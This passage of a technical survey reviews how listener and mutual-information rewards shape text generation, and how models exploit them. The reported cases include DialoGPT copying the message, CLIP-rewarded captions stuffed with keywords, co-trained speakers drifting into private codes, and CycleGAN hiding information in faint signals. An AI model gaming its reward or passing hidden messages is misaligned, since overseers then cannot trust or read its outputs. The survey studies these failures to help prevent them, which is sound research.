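The chatbot example used γ = 5. The instruction was to respond enthusiastically, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm used Facebook data to influence voters. Without guidance, the chatbot gave a sober summary. With guidance, it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the firm as "essentially hacking people's brains". The guided response followed the instruction but was somewhat less accurate.

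Researchers have tried several ways to keep the benefits of the subtraction without the damage. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) applies it only when the model is uncertain about the next token, because that is when a model is most likely to fall back on common phrases. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses guidance to make chatbots follow their developers' standing instructions, and excludes tokens with very low probability under ordinary decoding. This would remove the wrong word in the earlier example, however high its score. It would probably not stop a reply from restating the question, because once the reply has started to do so, each further word of the question is quite likely.

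*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) works with models that describe images and applies a penalty that grows as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues did the opposite in 2015, when they stopped penalizing later words because the grammar broke down there. Both methods start from the observation that the input loses influence as a model writes, but for image descriptions the bigger worry is that the later words no longer have much to do with the picture.

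## Reinforcement learning against a fixed listener

With rescoring, a program has to generate and compare candidates for every new message. Reinforcement learning moves that work into training, and here the reward comes from a listener with frozen parameters. Each policy-gradient update follows the average of

(r(x,y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x).

Here r is the reward, usually the listener's log L(x|y), and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the sampled replies. Moving the speaker's parameters in the direction of the last factor makes reply y more probable.

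As an invented example, suppose the message is "How old are you?" and the speaker samples four replies. The listener's log-probability for the message is −11 after "See you later", −9 after "I don't know", −5 after "Sixteen" and −1 after "How old am I?" Subtracting the average of −6.5 gives "Sixteen" a weight of 1.5 in the update and "How old am I?" a weight of 5.5, although only "Sixteen" answers the question.

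### Dialogue systems from 2016 to 2018

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, turned the listener score from the 2015 decoding experiments into a reward:

log p(y|x) / (words in y) + log L(x|y) / (words in x).

Both p and L are frozen networks trained on film subtitles. Dividing by length removes the advantage of short sentences. The term log p(y|x) discourages odd replies, much as a KL penalty does. But unlike a KL penalty, this reward doesn't encourage varied replies, so the speaker that maximizes it always gives the same reply to a given message.

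The speaker started as a copy of the ordinary dialogue network. At first, Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the last words of each reply and ordinary training to the rest. They then gradually extended reinforcement learning to whole replies.

In a second stage, two copies of the speaker talked to each other for up to five turns. The mutual information score now made up half of the reward. A quarter rewarded replies that were unlikely to get a dull response, such as "I have no idea", and a quarter rewarded turns that differed from the same speaker's previous turn. Judges preferred the resulting model's single replies 40% of the time, preferred the reranked ones 36% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. For whole conversations, they preferred the resulting model 72% of the time and reranking 12%.

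Most of the improvement was in longer conversations, which the two extra rewards were meant to improve, so the comparison can't show what training on mutual information alone would have done. The simulated speakers also sometimes repeated themselves, asking each other's name and age again and again, because the penalty for repetition only compared consecutive turns.

*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) used log L(x|y) alone as the informativeness reward, which makes it the Barber-Agakov bound. This reward, with a weight of 0.1, was combined with one from a discriminator, a network that learns to score human replies above generated ones. The speaker was rewarded for narrowing the gap between the two scores. The listener kept learning during training, so it was not strictly fixed.

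They also trained a version with the discriminator but without the informativeness reward, which shows what the reward added. On Reddit conversations, the reward raised BLEU from 1.83 to 2.04 and distinct-2 from 0.199 to 0.205. On Twitter, BLEU rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but distinct-2 fell from 0.102 to 0.092. Human judges saw little difference, finding the replies more informative than an ordinary network's 52.2% of the time with the reward and 51.3% without it. Some replies were specific but made no sense, such as "Though he didn't use a potato" in response to "Why would he throw a lighter at you?"

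### DialoGPT and the copied message

Unlike these two papers, *DIALOGPT* (2019) reports a speaker that learned to copy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues built their dialogue model on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 147 million Reddit exchanges. Reranking with a frozen listener worked well. Choosing the best of 16 samples raised distinct-2 from 26% to 46% and lowered BLEU slightly. They then used the listener's probability for the message as a reward, following the 2018 method. The reward rose steadily on validation data, but the model ended up repeating the message.

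The researchers had not seen this with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that can use every earlier word directly when producing the next one. The researchers suggest that transformers can get stuck in local optima because they can represent so much.

Part of this explanation is plausible. The 2018 network compressed the whole message into a single vector of 100 numbers before generating a reply, which makes word-for-word copying difficult. A transformer can look up each word of the message as it generates a reply, so its samples should include copies more often. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the speaker samples.

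Copying the instruction seems to me close to the global optimum, rather than a local one in which the speaker is trapped, because hardly any other reply could score higher under this reward. Korbak and colleagues showed that without a KL penalty, the best speaker puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A more capable network may just get closer to that optimum.

The training also differed in other ways. The 2018 speaker was trained against a discriminator, which would have learned to give copies low scores, since people rarely reply by repeating what someone has just said. The speaker also received a little ordinary training throughout. The 2016 network too could draw on individual words of the message, through an attention mechanism, but its reward included the ordinary likelihood of the reply.

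The form of the reward may also have mattered. The DialoGPT paper writes it as a probability, while the 2018 paper used a log-probability. Suppose a message has ten words, and the listener gives each word a probability of 0.05 after a generic reply, 0.1 after a good one and 0.9 after a copy. The probability of the whole message is then about 10⁻¹³, 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.35, respectively. In natural logarithms, the good reply scores 6.9 higher than the generic one, and the copy scores 22 higher than the good reply, so both differences affect training. If the reward is the probability itself, the good reply scores only about 10⁻¹⁰ higher than the generic one, and almost no replies except copies receive a meaningful reward.

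Finding out which of these differences caused the copying would require training both kinds of network on the same reward, and training the same transformer with and without a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues left regularized training to future work.

### What dialogue models do to learned quality scores

A later experiment suggests that the reward matters more than the type of network. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained Blenderbot, a transformer dialogue system, to maximize each of six automatic quality scores on each of three datasets. The scores come from neural networks that rate replies, and correlate reasonably well with human ratings. The researchers ran the training ten times for each of the 18 combinations and examined the run with the highest reward.

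All 18 cases ended in an obviously bad strategy. In 13, the system gave the same reply to everything, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" In three, it copied parts of the conversation, and in two, it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. One of the fixed replies was a string of swearing and asterisks, which scored 0.81 on a measure that gave human replies an average of 0.002.

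The same transformer thus copied under some rewards and not under others. A fixed reply has no mutual information with the message, so a listener would score it poorly. Rewarding informativeness should prevent fixed replies, the most common of these strategies, but it would encourage copying. Copying already does well on ordinary quality scores. Deriu and colleagues found that repeating the conversation outscored human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations.

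### Captions full of keywords

An image captioning system can't copy its input, but it can still stuff its output with keywords. The clearest examples come from captioning networks trained with CLIP, a model trained to match texts with images on some 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the text matches the image.

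Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used this similarity as a reward to get captions that distinguish an image from others. They first trained a network on human captions, then continued training it with different rewards, including CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image. They also tested how often another CLIP model could pick out the right image from the caption.

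| Training | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP reward | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar reward | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Given human captions, the CLIP model ranked the right image first only 29.5% of the time. By this measure, training with the CLIP reward produced captions more informative than human ones, but one of them ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The test used the same kind of model as the reward, so captions that exploit CLIP's weaknesses could do well on both.

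CLIP permits this because it is largely insensitive to word order and responds mostly to which things a text mentions. Suppose a simplified listener has a vector for each word and adds them to get the caption's vector. "Planes" is (1, 0), "terminal" is (0, 1), and a picture with a lot of planes and a bit of terminal is (2, 1). The caption "planes terminal" has the vector (1, 1) and a cosine of 0.95 with the picture, while "planes planes terminal" has a cosine of 1. Word order makes no difference, and words such as "the" and "at" add nothing. This reward therefore does nothing to keep the speaker's sentences grammatical and sometimes favors repetition.

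Cho and colleagues fixed this by adding a second score. They made bad captions automatically by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text vector to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical. At the same time they fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder, because a vector that ignores word order would not contain the information that the small network needs. The new reward was

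2 × (CLIP similarity score) + g.

The grammar term seems strong enough to matter, judging by the reported averages. The CLIP similarity score averaged 0.86 for the network trained on CLIP alone and 0.79 for the one with the grammar term. Doubled, the difference is about 0.13, so a caption that loses that much similarity still gains overall if g rises by more than 0.13. People preferred the repaired captions to those from CIDEr training by 51% to 31%, and to those from ordinary training by 49% to 42%.

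In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) compared several rewards, including PAC-S, a score from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions. They measured the average number of repeated words per caption.

| Reward | Repeated words per caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 1.4 | 129.0 |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| PAC-S | 5.1 | 40.7 |
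| Self-Cap | 2.6 | 81.4 |

For their own method, Self-Cap, the researchers trained captioners on the CLIP and PAC-S rewards, collected the flawed captions, and fine-tuned CLIP to reject them. The fine-tuned CLIP then served as the reward for a new captioner. Flaws that arose during optimization worked better for this than flaws added deliberately. Using the collected captions alone gave a CIDEr score of 81.4. The score fell to 60.4 when the researchers added human captions with words randomly repeated, removed, swapped or replaced, and to 41.2 when they used only those altered captions. With another image encoder, however, the separate grammar score of Cho and colleagues led to somewhat fewer repetitions than Self-Cap.

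Captions can also become more distinctive without a reward from a listener. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard training with a CIDEr reward narrows a network's vocabulary to common words. They briefly retrained only the network's last layer, giving more weight to words it had assigned low probability. The number of different words in its captions rose from 753 to 1,964, and a retrieval model ranked the right image first 33.5% of the time, up from 26.6%. CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 107.3, a much smaller drop than the CLIP reward caused.

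### Choosing a solution by reconstructing the question

A listener works better when another test has already removed the useless outputs. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang et al., 2021) deals with question answering where the training data contains the final answer but not the steps that lead to it. Many wrong solutions reach the right answer by chance. For example, if the answer is a year that the text mentions twice, a program can take it from the sentence about the wrong event.

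The researchers started with a list of solutions for each question, all of which give the correct answer. A solution might be a passage of text, a calculation or a database query. They then repeated two steps:

1. Draw a solution from the list according to the solver's current probabilities, and train a listener to reconstruct the question from it.
2. Find the solution on the list from which the listener can best reconstruct the question, and train the solver to produce that one.

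On questions about database tables, the solver reached 85.6% accuracy, against 84.1% for the best competing method of choosing solutions. The same network reached 86.2% when it trained on the correct queries. The method helped more when there were more wrong solutions to rule out. After training only on the 10,000 questions with the most candidate solutions, about 1,550 each on average, the solver got 46% of its queries right on the ordinary test questions, compared with less than 14% for two competing methods.

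Shao and colleagues also tried an older method that uses the listener's likelihood as a reward in reinforcement learning. They started from a solver already trained with the best competing method, which had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 72.35 on a test of reasoning about paragraphs. After 1,000 steps its score had dropped to 36.28, whereas their own method reached 72.92. They describe such rewards as unstable, and the score fell despite their attempts to stabilize the training. But the drop can't be attributed to the listener's score alone, because the older method also let the solver sample solutions that give wrong answers and rewarded it for spreading its probability over many solutions.

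Their listener learned along with the solver, so the two could have developed a private code. The fixed lists made this unlikely, because the solver could only learn solutions that produce the right answer.

### Discounting a reward that fires too often

Mutual information can also correct a reward that comes from another source. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in video games. The listener is a vision-language model that compares what the agent has done with the instruction and gives a reward when the two seem to match. Like CLIP, it often misses the order of events. It still gave high scores when the researchers swapped the order of two tasks or removed one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

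With these rewards alone, agents did 41% to 49% worse on average than agents that received a reward just for exploring new situations. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

max(match − p(instruction), 0).

Here match is 1 if the similarity exceeds a strict threshold and 0 otherwise, and p(instruction) is the share of time steps at which the model reported a match in the previous round of training. The reward is a simplified PMI, with the logarithms removed. If the model reports that the agent is climbing the ladder 80% of the time, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for a match is only 0.2. If it reports a match 1% of the time, the reward is 0.99. The agent can collect the reward only once per instruction.

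The results below are for one of the two reward models they tested, and the other showed the same pattern in most respects.

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid (navigation) | Crafter (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Strict threshold, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Threshold and discount | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
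| Threshold, discount and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The discount helped in the first two games and hurt in Crafter, possibly because it lowers the reward for any frequent match, including for instructions that the agent does often carry out. The combined reward was much better than exploration alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in Minigrid, and much worse in Crafter.

### Rewards for communication and reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

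Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, returned to text with a listener that did not have to recover the whole input. The speaker, a small language model, read a passage and wrote a summary. The listener, a frozen question-answering model, then tried to answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker's reward was the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. Because the speaker didn't see the question, it had to include whatever information the listener might need.

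The researchers expected that the speaker might copy the passage, so they tested two penalties to discourage this. Relative to the original passage, one penalized the summary's length and the other its surprisal, which is its negative log-probability under the listener model.

Without a penalty, summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of its length, and their content became more similar to the passage. No speaker in the main experiments copied the whole passage, though one did in a preliminary run. Training lasted only 240 steps, so copying might have become more common with longer training.

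With a strong length penalty, the summaries became telegraphic, dropping words such as "the" and "of". The listener did little to prevent this, since removing such words from the passages in a separate test lowered its accuracy only slightly. The surprisal penalty changed the language much less. A length penalty counts every word equally, but a predictable word adds little surprisal, and leaving it out can make the next word more surprising. The researchers had hoped that training the model to be understood would also improve its grammar, but it didn't with either penalty. When they tried to train a model from scratch this way, it soon produced nonsense.

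Cycle consistency adds a second direction. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) trains one model, G, to turn questions into answers and another, F, to turn answers into questions. Its loss is lower when F can recover the original question from G's answer. The idea comes from translating a sentence into another language and back. The general form also includes a loss for going from an answer to a question and back.

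The reconstruction loss can't prevent copying by itself. If both models return their input unchanged, then F(G(x)) = x and G(F(y)) = y, so both round trips are perfect. In translation, requiring the output to be in the other language would rule this out, but questions and answers can be in the same language, so something else has to keep one model answering and the other asking.

In other recent work, the reward compares the output directly with a text instead of using a listener. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages as training data for other language models. A verbatim copy would get the highest score for similarity of meaning, so the training also rewards quality, structure and length. Each reward made up for something the others missed. Removing the similarity reward lowered the average similarity to the original from 0.75 to 0.56, and removing the structure reward led the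 model to overuse Markdown formatting.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether a text was in a model's training data by rewarding the model for reproducing the text's continuation, which is hidden and so cannot be copied. Several of its rewards measure what share of the words or phrases in the true continuation also appear in the model's output, counting each only once, so repeating a word does not raise the score. But because the score divides by the size of the true continuation, adding many different guesses does not lower it, unless something else limits the output's length.

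### What separates the failures from the successes

| Experiment | Could the output repeat the input? | What else restricted or shaped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | Yes | No restriction reported | Copying |
| Captions with the CLIP reward | No | Only the starting network | Keyword stuffing |
| Captions with the grammar reward | No | A grammar score | Distinctive and more fluent |
| Adversarial information maximization | With difficulty | A discriminator and some ordinary training | Slightly more informative |
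| Summaries without a penalty | Yes | A hidden question | Longer and closer to the passage |
| Question reconstruction | Only in part | The solution had to give the right answer | More correct solutions |
| Instructions in games | No | A strict threshold and the rules of the game | Better in two of three games |

Freezing the listener did not prevent the failures. It should keep the speaker and listener from inventing a code together, but it also leaves the listener's weaknesses in place throughout the speaker's training. Making copying impossible was not enough either, as the CLIP captions show. Results were better when something other than the listener also restricted or judged the output.

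How strictly that other requirement is enforced also seems to matter. When a grammar score is added to the reward, a speaker will still break the grammar if doing so raises the listener's score enough. The lists of solutions worked as a filter, so no gain in reconstruction could make up for a wrong answer. Filters like this are possible when a program can check the answer, but most conversation can't be checked that way.

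The extra requirement also has to address the specific failure. A grammar score would probably not have helped DialoGPT, because a copied message is usually as grammatical as the original. A rule against copying would not have improved the captions.

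## Experiments in which speaker and listener learn together

In many experiments, the listener keeps learning from the speaker's messages instead of being frozen. The two can then earn full reward with any code they share, and the reward doesn't favor English.

Such a code can start by accident. Suppose a speaker describes pictures and happens to write "the the" slightly more often when there is a tent. A frozen listener would probably ignore this, but a learning listener picks up the pattern because it helps with guessing. The speaker then gets more reward for writing "the the" about tents and does so more often, which makes the pattern even more useful to the listener.

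Researchers call the resulting movement away from ordinary language *language drift*. It can also happen without a listener. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes nonstandard and sometimes illegible wording in leading language models, whose training rewards correct final answers and puts no pressure on the reasoning text. But a listener that adapts to the drift removes one of the few pressures against it.

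### Describing one picture out of two

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested what happens when people replace the listener. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick it out. Both receive a reward of 1 if the listener is right and −1 otherwise. The neural listener was either a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker, or a fixed listener, which had learned beforehand from human captions that shared few words with the captions of the other scene.

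The speakers learned in several ways. One started with no English and learned only from the reward, using 100 symbols with no preassigned meaning. In reward fine-tuning, the speaker first learned to write captions, and then training on the reward updated all its parameters. In multi-task training, the speaker learned from captions and the reward at the same time.

In learned reranking, the captioning network stayed frozen and proposed 20 captions, and only the reranker that chose among them learned from the reward. One reranker scored captions directly. The other, the noisy channel, multiplied the captioning network's probability for a caption by an estimate of how likely a listener would be to pick the right scene. It learned this estimate from the reward, whereas Andreas and Klein's similar score used a listener model trained beforehand.

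The table gives results for pairs of similar scenes, after training with a joint listener. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The last two columns give the log-probability of the messages under language models that were not part of the game.

| Speaker | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Log-probability as English | Log-probability given the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
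| Reward only | 98% | 50% | – | – |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% | −442 | −280 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Multi-task, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | −18.1 | −19.7 |
| Reranking, direct score | 92% | 81% | −10.2 | −8.8 |
| Reranking, noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

Success with the joint listener poorly predicted success with people. When the reward could change a speaker's captioning parameters, the speaker always did worse with people than the plain captioning network, which had not been trained on the game. The KL penalty reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. Reranking did better because its captioning network was frozen, so it kept producing captions regardless of the reward.

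Choosing from the frozen network's proposals is not very limiting here, because that network takes the target scene as input. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may be unrelated to the situation.

Training with the fixed listener raised success with people from 69% to 75% for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the direct reranker. The noisy channel barely changed (86% to 87%), and multi-task training fell from 71% to 68%. In the comparison with joint listeners, each speaker's result is based on 400 human judgments, so differences of two or three points may be chance. A fixed listener seems to help most when nothing else strongly ties the speaker to English, though it does not prevent every failure.

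### Drift in grammar, meaning and use

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. One of them, structural drift, is the loss of grammar and fluency, which they measure by a message's log-probability under a language model that isn't given the picture. Reward fine-tuning without a KL penalty scored −442 on this measure because it produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times.

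Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. For example, the direct reranker produced "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. The researchers measure semantic drift by the message's log-probability under a captioning model that sees the target, and by its word overlap with human captions. Broken grammar also lowers these scores, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the words have changed meaning.

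Pragmatic drift is a gap between how people and the speaker's partner, the joint listener, interpret a message. The researchers estimate it by subtracting people's success rate from the joint listener's. The gap is 48 points for the speaker that learned from reward alone and 11 points for the direct reranker.

To find out whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, they let the reranker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from the reward, people succeeded 92% of the time and the joint listener 88%. When the image-processing networks of both speaker and listener learned too, the joint listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

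In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. Perhaps the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for the darker picture, which would be fingerprinting with human sentences. Choosing among five captions can convey up to 2.3 bits, and the game needs only 1, so they could still share a code even if every message had to be grammatical and true.

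### Hidden information in translated images

An image translation system satisfied its objective in a similar way. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied a system in which one network turns aerial photographs into maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the photograph, and two discriminators check that the maps and photographs look realistic.

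When the photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof, the second network reproduced the dots from a map on which the roof looked solid gray. The first network had hidden the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 of the 256 brightness levels changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoothly varying noise had little effect, so most of the hidden information was not in the visible map.

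This was almost unavoidable, since many different photographs correspond to the same map. A map without the faint pattern therefore can't contain enough information to recover the photograph, but the objective required recovering it. The discriminator made the maps look right but did not eliminate the pattern. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the network produce any photograph the researchers chose.

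Because the code is fragile, disturbing the output before the listener receives it may remove the code. *StegoGAN* (2024) mentions later systems that train the translation to withstand small disturbances and others that replace the reconstruction objective with a contrastive one. For text, paraphrasing a message before passing it on should remove codes based on punctuation or choice of synonyms, but not a code based on which true fact the speaker mentions.

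### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

Translation makes changes in meaning easier to see, because there is a correct sentence to compare with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used one network to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. Both networks first learned from human translations and were then trained together. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and the second learned to produce that sentence from whatever English it received.

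BLEU measures shared word sequences. The German score shows how well the pair solved the task, and the English score shows how far the language between them drifted. In this experiment, the general language model was trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
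| With a general language model in the reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With that language model and image matching | 23.7 | 27.9 |

About three quarters of the gain in German from unconstrained training could be achieved without changing the English. Achieving the rest lowered the English score by almost 15 BLEU points. One pair of networks came to use "punk" for "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. It did this in 15 of the 35 sentences where the correct English contained "child".

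Lee and colleagues first added the English sentence's log-probability under a language model to the reward. This restored much of the grammar but could also remove content, because using common words is the safest way to raise such a score. In one example, an old man in a black jacket became "a old man in a jacket", followed by stray quotation marks, which are frequent in the language model's training text. The network's English contained 32% of the adjectives in the correct translation without a constraint, but only 21% with this reward.

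The researchers then added a score from an image-matching model, which measured how well the English sentence fitted a photograph of the scene. Adjective recall rose to 33%, and they no longer found swaps like "punk". The image-matching model acts as a second listener. It had already learned to match English captions with photographs and did not change during the game, so giving "punk" a private meaning would lower the score. Without the language model, image matching raised English BLEU only from 12.4 to 14.2. The method also needs a photograph for every training sentence, and English descriptions of most instructions have no matching photograph.

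### Periodic imitation

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a remedy for the same translation game that needs no photographs. They took the idea from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Training repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and a copy of the listener together on the game for 4,000 steps.
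3. Have the teacher translate sentences, and train the student to imitate them for 200 steps.
4. Train the student's listener for 300 steps so that it can follow the updated student.

The imitation phase is short so that the student learns the teacher's regular habits before its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's under a separate language model. When the researchers stopped the procedure and continued with ordinary joint training, the English quickly got worse, so the procedure limits drift only while it is running.

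| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Joint training | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Joint training with human translations, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Joint training with human translations, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Joint training with human translations, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

The simpler alternative in the middle rows keeps some ordinary training on human translations throughout. With a weight of 1, it came within a point of seeded iterated learning in German and was slightly better in English. Seeded iterated learning therefore makes most sense when good human data is scarce or far from the task. It requires extra training, and the lengths of the phases matter, because a teacher that trains for too long has already drifted by the time the student imitates it. Rare words still caused nonsense, such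 as "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall.

In a small test, people who saw the French sentence preferred the new method's English to that of ordinary joint training 88% of the time. They preferred it to the original network's English 60% of the time, but that preference could be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, and it did worse than no penalty in both languages. They blame the part of the penalty that encourages random variation. The choice of reference model was probably also a problem, since it was a language model of English captions that never saw the French sentence. Write q for its distribution. For a French sentence X and its English translation Y, the penalty then splits into

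average KL divergence = I(X;Y) + KL divergence of the overall distribution of Y from q.

So the penalty directly discourages the English from depending on the French. A reference model given the same input as the speaker avoids this problem.

### Testing with listeners the speaker has never met

A speaker can develop a language that works with only one listener even if that listener is frozen. In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to describe one of three pictures of colored shapes so that a frozen neural listener could pick it out. They then tested the speakers with other listeners that had learned the same kind of descriptions from different data.

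A speaker with a vocabulary of 15 tokens, all related to the task, succeeded 99% of the time with the listener it trained with and 80% of the time with new listeners. A speaker with a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens still succeeded 98% of the time with its training listener, but only 37% of the time with new ones, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens this second speaker used came from the vocabulary of the shape descriptions.

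The listener had learned what "blue circle" means, but it was also highly confident about strings it had never encountered, and the speaker found some that happened to produce the right choice. Wang and colleagues therefore used the average prediction of up to 30 separately trained listeners. Suppose a meaningless string makes each of 30 listeners almost certain, but ten choose each of three pictures. The average probability of the right picture is then one third, no better than a random guess. Given "blue circle", nearly all of the listeners would choose the right picture.

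The gap between training listeners and new ones closed as the number of listeners grew. With 30 listeners, the share of tokens from the task vocabulary rose to only 48%, so agreement among listeners did not fully restore ordinary English. Using 30 listeners also requires training each on separate data and running all of them while the speaker learns. Switching off random parts of a single listener to imitate a group takes less compute, but it did not help because the variants still gave confident predictions for the same nonsense.

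Swapping the listener can also expose a code in text that reads well. In a natural language autoencoder, a speaker describes a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in English, and a listener reconstructs the activations from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained such pairs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the listener came to rely on some false statements. With an independently trained listener, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse listener.

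The speaker in these systems first learns to write summaries of the preceding text, and a KL penalty then keeps it close to that style, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Reconstruction and usefulness can still conflict. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 rounds. Scores on all their tests of usefulness improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model was solving a math problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the original text word for word would also satisfy the objective.

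### When the speaker always sends the same message

In the experiments described so far, more pressure to be informative has meant more drift. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, found the opposite problem. The speaker sees a few examples of a rule for transforming colored grids, such as rotating them, and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The listener sees only the symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule to that grid. The symbols start with no meaning, so there is no ordinary language to preserve.

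When the speaker learned only from the listener's success, with rules of one, two and three steps mixed from the start, it ended up sending nearly the same message for every rule. This state sustains itself because the listener learns to ignore messages that carry no information, and then no change in the message can increase the reward.

| Training from reward | New three-step rules applied correctly |
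|---|---|
| All rules mixed from the start | 2.3% |
| Two-step rules first | 3.2% |
| Single steps first, then pairs, then triples | 15.8% |
| All rules mixed, with an information term | 15.0% |

Staging probably helps because a constant message does badly when the listener has to tell a few dozen equally likely single steps apart. The information term makes a constant message costly directly. For each position in the message, it adds

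−0.1 × [H(average of p) − average of H(p)]

to the speaker's loss, where p is the speaker's distribution over symbols for one set of examples and both averages run over a batch. The bracket estimates the mutual information between the examples and the symbol, H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is zero for a constant message.

Listeners that had not trained alongside the speaker could also learn the repaired codes. A new listener trained only on the frozen speaker's messages applied 11% to 12% of the new three-step rules correctly, compared with at most 3% for listeners trained on the collapsed speakers' messages. More varied messages were not enough by themselves. Another change to the reward roughly doubled the number of different messages for single steps, but listeners still got only 1.9% of new three-step rules right.

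Capone also ran a pilot with two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. Without the information term, the code collapsed in all eight runs, including four with staged training. With the term, seven of the eight saved versions that Capone evaluated had an informative code, and those seven applied 6% to 8% of new three-step rules correctly, compared with 1.3% for a control. The models exchanged symbols with no English meaning, so the pilot can't show what the term does to English. It also used a different reward from the main experiments, and some runs broke down numerically before the end. However, the code in the main networks never collapsed with a second set of rules, and none of four proposed explanations predicted which sets would cause collapse.

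The term can both fix collapse and cause drift because it rewards differences between messages regardless of what they mean. In the grid game, any symbol can stand for any rule, because the listener can learn any assignment and the task reward depends on producing the right grid. The assignment matters when the outputs already have meanings, as with short and long replies to "Be brief" and "Be thorough". Even in the grid game, the term alone would also reward messages that reveal the colors in the examples but nothing about the rule.

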